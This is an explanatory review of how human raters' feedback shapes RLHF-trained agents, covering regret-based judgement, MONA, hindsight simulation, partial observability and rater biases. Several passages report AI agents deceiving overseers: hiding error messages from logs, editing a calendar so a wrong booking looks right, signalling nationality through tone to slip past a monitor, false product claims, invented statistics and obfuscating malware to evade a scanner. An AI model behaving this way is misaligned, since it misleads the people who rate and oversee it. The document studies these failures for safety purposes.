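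If people do judge by regret, a developer can also learn more from their choices. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 points and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A rater who consistently goes by the reward collected ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so a developer can't tell from her choices whether the agent should gamble. A rater who goes by regret prefers both gambling clips, even the losing one, to the safe clip if the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues connect this to the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility, since ranking results gives only their order.

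When people choose between clips based on the reward collected, their choices also can't show whether a constant was added to every step. In the corridor, clips A and B tie whether the robot loses or earns a point at each step. But a robot that earns a point at each step could earn more by never reaching the charger.

People may also interpret the scoring task differently. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only three cards on the board that satisfied the game's rules. A wrong answer could contain one or two of the right cards, come close to satisfying the rules, or both. Seven people gave partial credit only for coming close to the rules, nine only for having some of the right cards, and 20 for both.

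Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a formula to each person's scores, used it to score robot moves on ten million smaller boards, and trained a separate model on each set of scores. The worst model found the right cards on 3.2% of new boards, and the best on 100%. Either kind of partial credit gives the right answer the highest score, so people who agree on the goal and score sensibly can still be very good or very bad teachers for a particular algorithm. People who knew more about machine learning weren't significantly better teachers.

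### Agents that circle for praise

The worst failures happen when an algorithm treats praise as a reward to accumulate. People tend to give more praise than criticism. In Thomaz and colleagues' experiment, 69.8% of rewards were positive on average. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive reward than negative, including several whose agents played Tetris terribly.

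Suppose a robot can walk in a loop that earns it more praise than criticism, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. It can repeat the loop forever, but reaching the goal ends the task and the praise. If future rewards aren't discounted, circling has an infinite return, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. With a discount γ below 1, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 50 if γ is 0.99 and about 1.7 if γ is 0.7.

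Knox and Stone trained new agents on reward models from 19 of the people who had trained the car, using different discount factors (γ). With no discounting (γ = 1), the agents got the worst possible result on all 19 models. The researchers watched five of these agents, and each kept repeating a loop. In a second experiment, 42 people trained a robot to cross a small grid, and 35 of their reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Half of the people who gave more criticism than praise still created such a loop.

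Short-sighted learning avoids the problem. With γ = 0, the agent only compares the scores of the actions it can take now. If a step towards the goal scores 1 and a step round the loop scores 0.5, it heads for the goal, however much praise it could collect by circling. In the grid, agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than agents with γ = 1. But a short-sighted agent learns only which actions people praised, so it may choose badly when the situation changes.

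Knox and Stone made longer-sighted learning work in the grid by sending the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal. It could then continue to earn praise, so finishing no longer ended its chance of reward. With this change, agents learned about equally well with every γ below 1. The researchers then blocked the usual route of the agents that had learned the task. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way to the goal, whereas none did with γ at 0 or 0.7.

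This fix worked with an algorithm that could update the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, algorithms usually concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone tried such an algorithm, the median agent took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, up from 70. They suspect that praise made the nearby squares look better than squares the agent had never visited, so the agent stayed where it was.

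### When advantage is mistaken for reward

Choices between clips can cause similar trouble. Suppose raters choose by regret, but a developer assumes they choose by total reward. The model then learns, for each step, the negative of its regret, which is the step's advantage relative to the best behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens when an agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers.

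If the numbers are exact, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking a best action. In the corridor, a step towards the charger counts 0 and a step away counts −2. The agent may even learn faster than it would from the true rewards, because each number already reflects later rewards.

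However, comparisons between clips of equal length don't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's number. Suppose the model learns numbers that are 1.5 too high. A step towards the charger now counts +1.5 and a step away counts −0.5, and the model predicts raters' choices as well as before. But one step back and one step forward now earn +1 in total, so the robot can keep earning reward by going back and forth forever without charging. If the numbers are too low, an agent may hurry to end a task it should continue.

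Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with a program that chose between clips by regret. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned numbers with one that took the action with the highest number at each step. The agents performed differently in 75 runs. Knox and colleagues had predicted which would do better based on whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total and whether ideal behaviour would end the task. Their predictions were right in 73 of the 75, and in the other two both agents did nearly as well as possible.

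A developer can reduce the error by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with every step after the end fixed at 0. This gives the model a zero point, but it didn't completely remove the error in the experiments. Choosing the action with the highest number at each step avoids the error, because adding a constant to every action's number doesn't change which action has the highest.

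In effect, developers already do this with chatbots, because they usually score each answer separately. If the scores were rewards, choosing the highest-scoring answer would be hard to justify, because a clarifying question might score low now and lead to a much better answer later. If they are advantages, raters have already taken the later answer into account, so choosing the highest score is correct. Knox and colleagues therefore prefer to read these scores as advantages, even though the training code is the same either way. The distinction would matter if a developer added up the same scores over a whole conversation or a long agent run. A chatbot could then raise its total by asking unnecessary questions, as long as each scored above zero.

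### Teaching raters the assumed reading

A developer could also try to change how raters answer so that their choices fit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this with a similar delivery game. They first taught everyone what each object and road surface was worth.

The first was to display each clip's total reward or regret next to it. This requires the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't have, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all. The second was to train people to calculate one of the two quantities and have them practise choosing by it. The third was to change only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for reward collected) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"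 (for regret).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured whether people's choices moved towards the target reading. They also learned reward functions from those choices and judged from graphs whether the reward functions led to nearly perfect play more often.

| Method | Target reading | People (method / control) | Choices moved towards target | Better learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Reward collected | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
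| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Reward collected | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Reward collected | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Reward collected | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

In the new game, people steered a spaceship and had to learn new point values. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and to follow the method than those trained in reward collected, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. Regret training also had less room to improve people's choices, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted the reward collected. This is further evidence that regret is closer to how people naturally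 judge clips.

A last experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people choose by the change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making, which was meant to move them towards regret, had no significant effect. So a developer can't assume that a question works as intended without testing it.

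Except in the display experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. Each person made dozens of choices, and the statistical tests compare individual choices, so they probably make the effects look more certain than they are.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. In their experiments, they could check the learned rewards against the points everyone had been taught, but a developer who doesn't know what raters want can't do this. A rater trained to count only the reward collected should choose the car that is speeding towards the wall, even if she would much rather have the other one. Her answers would fit the model better, but the developer would learn less from them about what she wants. In the training experiment, people's choices did shift towards the reward collected, and the rewards learned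 from those choices got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what such choices can reveal.

Asking about decisions can also mislead, because a rater may think an agent decided well and still care a great deal that the result was bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate answers for different readings. One set could show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the Lisbon trip, a developer could ask the rater separately how good the trip is and how sensibly the agent booked it.

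## What the rater can see and foresee

A rater can judge at any point how sensibly an agent is booking a trip to Lisbon, perhaps most fairly before she knows the result, but she can't say how good the trip is until the agent has booked it. So a developer has to decide when to ask for scores and what to show the rater. If she scores a plan in advance, she has to predict its results. Once the run is finished, she can look at the results, but the agent may have influenced what she finds.

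Suppose again that the right trip is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and that before the outcome is known, buying the ticket at once should score 5 and checking the dates first should score 8. A rater who thinks the dates nearly always match may give both plans a 9, and scoring more plans won't correct her mistake. A rater who goes by results gives every finished run a 10 or a 0. One such score is weak evidence of how good the plan was, but the average over many runs gets close to 5 for buying at once and 8 for checking first. With about 18 runs of each plan, the expected gap between the averages is twice its standard error.

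Rare disasters are harder to catch this way. If a plan has a 0.1% chance of leaking the company's customer records, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs will produce no leak, in which case raters who see only the results will have nothing to object to. Someone who reads the plan beforehand might ask why an agent booking a flight needs the customer database.

### Approval instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method meant to stop agents from learning to cheat over several steps. The method relies on the overseer's foresight.

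For example, suppose an agent earns 10 points if the dates of its booking match the calendar. It could change the meeting date in the calendar and then buy a cheap ticket for the wrong week. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the calendar change credit for the 10 points it makes possible later. MONA leaves out the future reward and uses the overseer's opinion instead:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

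r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The approval is close to an advantage. The agent learns to maximise the total one step at a time, as in TAMER. The overseer gives her approval without seeing what the action led to.

The agent's reward for the calendar change is now only the overseer's rating of it. If she sees no point in the change and rates it 0, but rates a search for flights 2, the agent learns to search for flights. This works even if she doesn't realise that the change was the first half of a trick.

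But if she thinks the change is a helpful correction and approves it, the agent will learn to make it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. MONA also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't follow. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring instead of MONA.

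### How good does the foresight have to be?

Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The task ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn nearly twice as much by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

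A program computed the approval from the expected return of an agent that behaves as intended. When the approval reflected this perfect foresight, an agent that optimised one step at a time did what the designers wanted, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. The more random noise the researchers then added to the approval, the further ahead the agent had to look to solve the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which the agent did well without cheating.

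However, a developer would have to find that horizon, and may not be able to tell when an agent has started to cheat. Random noise is also a mild kind of error, whereas people's forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction each time, like those of the rater who thinks that dates nearly always match.

Another experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to review invented loan applications. The model first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A second model read the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality.

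With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model summarized this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

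In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. So the penalty may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers suspect that it was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed where the approval came from. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model still optimised one step at a time, but the cheating came back. Summaries that hinted at nationality helped the frozen copy decide correctly, so they earned more approval.

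The same thing could happen if an overseer asked better forecasters for help. Farquhar and colleagues consider a prediction market in which traders bet on how well each summary will score. Traders who noticed the hidden hint would bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict an action's usefulness herself.

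The approval in these experiments came from a program in the grid task and from language models in the loan task, not from people. The experiments show how an agent behaves when it learns from approval of a certain quality, but they don't measure how well people can foresee the results of an agent's actions.

### Showing raters the consequences

A shopper who asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution can't check the answer until the television arrives. If she rates the chat straight away, a chatbot that falsely promises 8K may score better than one that admits the shop has no such television. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes showing raters the consequences before they rate the chat. It uses simulated consequences because letting people suffer real ones would be slow and sometimes unethical.

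In the main experiment by Liang and colleagues, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a shopper who talked to a chatbot and then bought one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, and some shoppers couldn't see the prices either. The simulated shopper then said which of two chats it preferred, straight after the decision in one version and after learning how the purchase had turned out in the other. Liang and colleagues trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these preferences.

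They also scored the shopper's actual result. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the shopper's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

When the chatbot learned from immediate preferences, the shopper's satisfaction rose during training, but their true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and utility rose together when the chatbot learned from hindsight instead.

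Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants asked about a product's features and price, decided whether to buy it, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
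| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returns) | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost the same, even though customers who used the chatbot trained on immediate preferences would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss something important. It is weaker evidence about training on people's hindsight, because people only tested the finished chatbots and a language model supplied the preferences for training. The outcome was also unusually clear, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. People who bought nothing learned nothing more before the second rating, so a chatbot would not have lost points in that rating for talking someone out of a suitable product. But the average utility of 0.43 suggests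 the chatbot trained with hindsight didn't just discourage people from buying.

### Outcome bias

Knowing how things turned out can distort a rater's opinion of the decision, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their results. The students knew everything the person making the decision had known, but they still rated that person's thinking as better when the result was good than when it was bad. Students who were asked about this said results shouldn't count, but they counted them anyway.

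Whether this matters depends on whether the developer wants to measure outcomes or decisions. The lucky Lisbon booking deserves its 10 for how the trip turned out, but not for the decision to book it. A developer who asks for both scores and adds them may count luck twice.

A simple precaution is to ask the rater about the decision first, with the record cut off before the result, and then show her the result and ask about the trip. That way, the result can't influence her answer about the decision. This takes longer, and it only works if she can follow the agent's reasoning without knowing the result.

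### Can the agent change the evidence?

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight should be safe. A shopper's forecast depends on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chat as long as the simulator never sees it, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

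Farquhar and colleagues reply that this addresses a single-step problem, in which a system tells people what they want to hear. They worry about agents that act over many steps, for which feedback based on results restores the incentive to cheat. They cite the loan task as evidence.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A shop's chatbot can change a shopper's beliefs about a television, but not the television itself. An agent with access to files and accounts can change the facts that a simulator or rater will later rely on. If it has altered the calendar, an accurate simulation will show a booking that matches the altered dates, and the rater will be satisfied. Hiding the chat from the simulator doesn't help, because the calendar itself is wrong.

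Hindsight is therefore most useful when the evidence comes from a source the agent can't influence. For the Lisbon trip, the developer could get the date from the meeting's organiser and the booking from the airline. When there is no such source, MONA removes the agent's incentive to prepare the evidence in advance, but the agent can still gain by making each step sound more useful than it is. Neither experiment used people's scores to train an agent that could act on the world, so it isn't clear which of these problems would be worse in practice.

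### An error the rater can't see

Even after a run has ended, the rater may see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an agent learns from such a rater. The rater sees a log, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers runs with a higher expected return under that belief. The developer then trains the agent as if the rater had seen everything.

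In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second program that needs it. It can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose the rater dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than an open one. When the log shows only the driver, she thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure.

| What happened | True return | What the log shows | Return the rater expects |
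|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations work | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| The second fails openly | −4 | A success and an error | −4 |
| The second fails, error hidden | −5 | One success | −2 |
| The agent stops after the driver | 1 | One success | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If the second installation works half the time, an agent that logs its errors has a true return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater estimates it correctly. An agent that hides its errors has a true return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but the rater estimates it as 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training on the rater's preferences therefore produces an agent that hides its errors, even though she dislikes hidden errors most. To prevent this, she would have to be at least 83% sure that a log with only one success conceals a failure.

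She might learn to be that suspicious. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would score it correctly on average. In the example, she would realise that a log with one success always means a hidden failure. She would then give the dishonest agent a 3 and the honest one a higher score. But a reward model trained on her earlier preferences wouldn't reflect this change.

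Too much suspicion can instead train the agent to attempt installations that will probably fail. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after the driver and collect 1 point. If the rater is 90% sure that a log with one success conceals a failure, she values stopping at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Openly attempting the second installation has an expected return of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. Training then favours the attempt, since even a visible failure scores −4, which is better than the −4.4 she gives for stopping.

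Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for an agent getting a better score by making the rater overestimate it, and "overjustification" for an agent giving up real value to keep her from underestimating it. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an agent that is best by her scores but not truly best must show at least one of these problems relative to the truly best agent.

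A developer who knew what the rater believed could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, which is the example in the table. When the second installation works in that example, the log looks the same whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors, so the developer can't learn from the rater's preferences how she would compare those two runs. With real people, the developer would also have to find out what each of them assumes about things they haven't seen.

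### More convincing but no more correct

A rater who has everything in front of her may still lack the time or skill to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. It used two models that were small for their time. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

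For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a more general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering then judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

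| Task | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than before it, so lack of effort doesn't explain this.

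The trained model made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments for wrong answers also contained contradictions less often. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so people relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a person wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

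These results were widely taken as a warning about RLHF, but they are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments remain unchecked, but it would be unwise to cite the rises in the table as the normal effect of RLHF.

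This criticism applies less to the error rates before RLHF, when people misjudged 31% to 43% of outputs even though training had not yet rewarded the models for misleading them. Liang and colleagues' chatbots also support the general idea, since one learned to make false claims that the shopper couldn't check. In that study, a language model rather than a person preferred the misleading chats during training, but people gave the resulting chatbot good ratings until they learned the outcome.

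### Reviewing long runs

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to check one argument or one program at a time. An agent that repairs software gives a rater far more to check, averaging 61 steps per run in Shen and colleagues' data. At ten seconds per step, a rater would need about ten minutes to read one run and 175 hours to read all 63,000 steps in *Failure as a Process* once.

The rater is also more likely to object to something harmless in a long record. If she wrongly marks 2% of good steps, she has a 71% chance of marking at least one in a run of 61. This may partly explain why Shen and colleagues' engineer marked steps that had done no harm.

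People who don't have time to read everything look for shortcuts. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study searched programs for lines that often cause errors and ran a few simple tests. The obvious shortcut for rating an agent is to look only at the final screen and the agent's own report. These would show that the Lisbon booking matches the calendar, but not that the agent changed the calendar at step 4.

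More detailed logs only partly solve this problem. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, an agent can install a program silently or with a long log that the rater would rather not read. If she distrusts the silent installation, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

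A summary saves time, but whoever writes it can sway the reader. In the loan task, the summaries influenced the decision through their tone, and the model that checked them penalised almost nothing. A person might have done better, but each summary looks reasonable on its own, and the bias is visible only when the Welsh and English versions are side by side. Developers can check an agent's reports the same way, by changing one fact that shouldn't matter, running the agent again and comparing what it writes.

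Expertise alone is not enough, since the students who misjudged 31% of the programs all had experience with Python. Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with beginners, so we can't tell how much their experience helped. More time probably helps. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people can answer such questions with enough time to read the passage properly. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to have fewer runs reviewed more thoroughly, at least when errors would be serious.

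AI systems can also help the rater by splitting a task into parts, writing tests, criticising an output or arguing against each other in front of her. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have mostly not tested such help on errors subtle enough to mislead people. Shen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution with agent runs, because the AI judges in that study also marked many harmless steps. A rater who reviews only the steps such a judge marked may reject some of the false alarms, but she won't see the mistakes it missed.

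Farquhar and colleagues warn that using an AI monitor's verdicts as a training signal may teach an agent to evade the monitor. For example, an agent meant to make money might learn to send malicious software, which a scanner catches. If training then penalises whatever the scanner detects, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

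They advise making each step in MONA no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the Lisbon agent, that could mean asking a rater to approve the ticket purchase as a separate step before the agent pays, with the fare conditions and the organiser's original invitation on the screen.

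## How wording, order and memory change the score

A rater with the right documents and enough time may still give the same Lisbon booking a 5 on one form and a 7 on another, for reasons unrelated to the booking's quality. One form might show a suggested score or mention failures instead of successes, or the rater might have just scored a run that went very badly.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on behavioural research to explain such shifts. People often have no existing preference to report, so they form one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. A small change in the question can therefore change the answer. These answers can still be useful. If a rater chooses answer A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. But the Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead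 of 1.1 if she always picks the answer on the left and A happened to be there 75% of the time.

The classic experiments on these effects used general-knowledge questions, gambles and cold water, and the follow-ups on AI mostly use single chatbot answers. Applying their results to long agent runs takes some guesswork.

### Suggested scores

An anchor is a number that people see before they make an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. Jacowitz and Kahneman showed people either 100 or 50,000, then asked how many babies are born in the United States each day. People who saw the larger number gave larger estimates. *Ok Google* notes that a large replication project, Many Labs 1, found the effect again, and *Online panels in social science research* found it in estimates of Mount Everest's height in every sample it tested, including crowdworkers.

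*Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* measured how far an anchor shifts people's estimates. Participants made an estimate, saw an anchor above or below it, and then revised their estimate. They moved about halfway towards the anchor, except when it was very far away. If scores behave the same way, a rater who would have given a run a 6 will give it about a 7 after seeing a suggested score of 8.

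Irrelevant numbers seem to matter less. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* compared people's estimates of the number of African countries with their phone numbers. Students' estimates were weakly linked to their phone numbers. Crowdworkers' estimates showed no significant link, although some workers may have looked up the answer.

People readily follow relevant suggestions from an AI system. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels first agreed with 81–87% of them, even when told that the labels came from an AI. With suggestions,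 the number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made workers more confident but didn't save time.

Some of the suggestions may have been right, so not all of the change was error. But the new labels couldn't serve as an independent check on GPT-4. When Schroeder and colleagues used them as the correct answers, GPT-4's score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The task was to label text rather than score behaviour, but some datasets of agent runs use the same procedure. In *Failure as a Process*, for example, people reviewed labels that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted.

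The obvious remedy is to hide the model's suggestion until the rater has answered, so that her first answer is independent of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does this for another text-labelling task, and the model's labels still helped people find examples they had overlooked. A rater who then revises her answer can move towards the suggestion, so a developer should keep both answers.

### Neighbouring runs

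Raters also judge a run by the other runs they see. The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which *Being paid relatively well most of the time* applies to payments, describes a judgement J as a compromise:

J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items, F is its rank, and both run from 0 to 1. The weight w sets how much R matters compared with F.

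Suppose a rater cares only about how much money the agent saves on a trip. She scores five runs from 0 to 10, and one of them saves $60. With w = 0.5, its score depends on the other four:

| Savings in the other four runs | R | F | Score for the $60 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $80, $90, $100 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| $0, $10, $20, $100 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| −$100, $80, $90, $100 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

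In the second row, the same run gains 2.5 points because most of the other runs are worse. In the last row, one run that wastes $100 widens the range, which raises the score by a point compared with the first row.

Scoring runs relative to others in the same batch can hide progress. If raters went only by rank, every batch would average 5, however good the runs were. A developer who had last month's and this month's agents scored in separate batches would conclude that nothing had improved.

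Judgements of sweet drinks, tips, wages and personalities support the theory. Most of these vary along one dimension, whereas agent runs differ in many ways at once, so the formula may predict their scores less well. A developer can guard against the problem by mixing runs from both agents in each batch, so that raters judge both agents against the same runs. It should also help to start every rater on the same practice runs, including some very bad and very good ones. *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026) examines whether people can form useful rating categories from just a few items. If they can, the practice runs could largely determine how a rater uses the scale.

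### The order of the options

When two answers appear side by side, people may favour one position. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have remembered the second answer better, or the second answer may have come from a stronger model more often. Annotators also scored helpfulness before they chose, and the second answer came out ahead by a similar margin. That fits the stronger-model explanation but doesn't rule out the memory one, because annotators could see both answers when they scored them.

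Wang and colleagues contrast this gap of 5 points with position effects of 25% to 75% in earlier AI judges. Newer judges can be much less sensitive to position. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's chance of being ranked first varied only from 17.9% to 22.4% with its position. The direction of the bias varies by model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first of five positions, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last.

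Randomizing the order of answers is an easy way to correct for position bias. Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A, and being shown second adds 5 percentage points. A wins 80% of the time when it comes second and 70% when it comes first, so random order brings the average back to 75%. Individual choices are still biased, but no system benefits overall. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared balanced orders with the same number of judgements in one fixed order. Balancing brought AI judges significantly closer to people's ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and never made them worse. It helped only when the judge started with a strong bias.

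Developers should also randomise when a rater sees each run. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may shift raters' judgements systematically, though it presents this as a plausible hypothesis to test. If tired raters are harsher, an agent whose runs always come at the end of a shift will look worse than it is.

### Two wordings of the same question

"90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" contain the same information, but people make different choices after reading them. This is a framing effect. In another old example, Rugg asked some Americans whether their country should forbid public speeches against democracy and others whether it should allow them. More people opposed forbidding the speeches than supported allowing them. According to *Ok Google*, Many Labs 1 replicated this result too.

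A developer could run into the same problem when choosing whether to ask raters "Would you let the agent buy a non-refundable ticket without asking?" or "Would you forbid the agent to buy a non-refundable ticket without asking?", or whether to describe an agent's record as "9 of 10 bookings correct" or "1 of 10 bookings wrong". None of these framing experiments involved AI agents. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did shift some choices by changing the question, but their questions meant different things, which makes the shift easier to defend than one between two questions that mean the same thing.

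Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for wording effects by giving raters equivalent questions in different words. However, some answers will change even when the question stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. One rater switching after a rewording is therefore weak evidence that the wording mattered. The developer has to check whether raters tend to switch in the same direction, which is easiest if a random half of them gets each wording. If the two halves differ, there may be no neutral wording to use instead, but the developer can average the results and will know how much the wording matters.

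### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Sometimes a person's answers conflict because the developer asked for a choice in one place and a price in another. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated this with pairs of bets that pay about the same on average. For example:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
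| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

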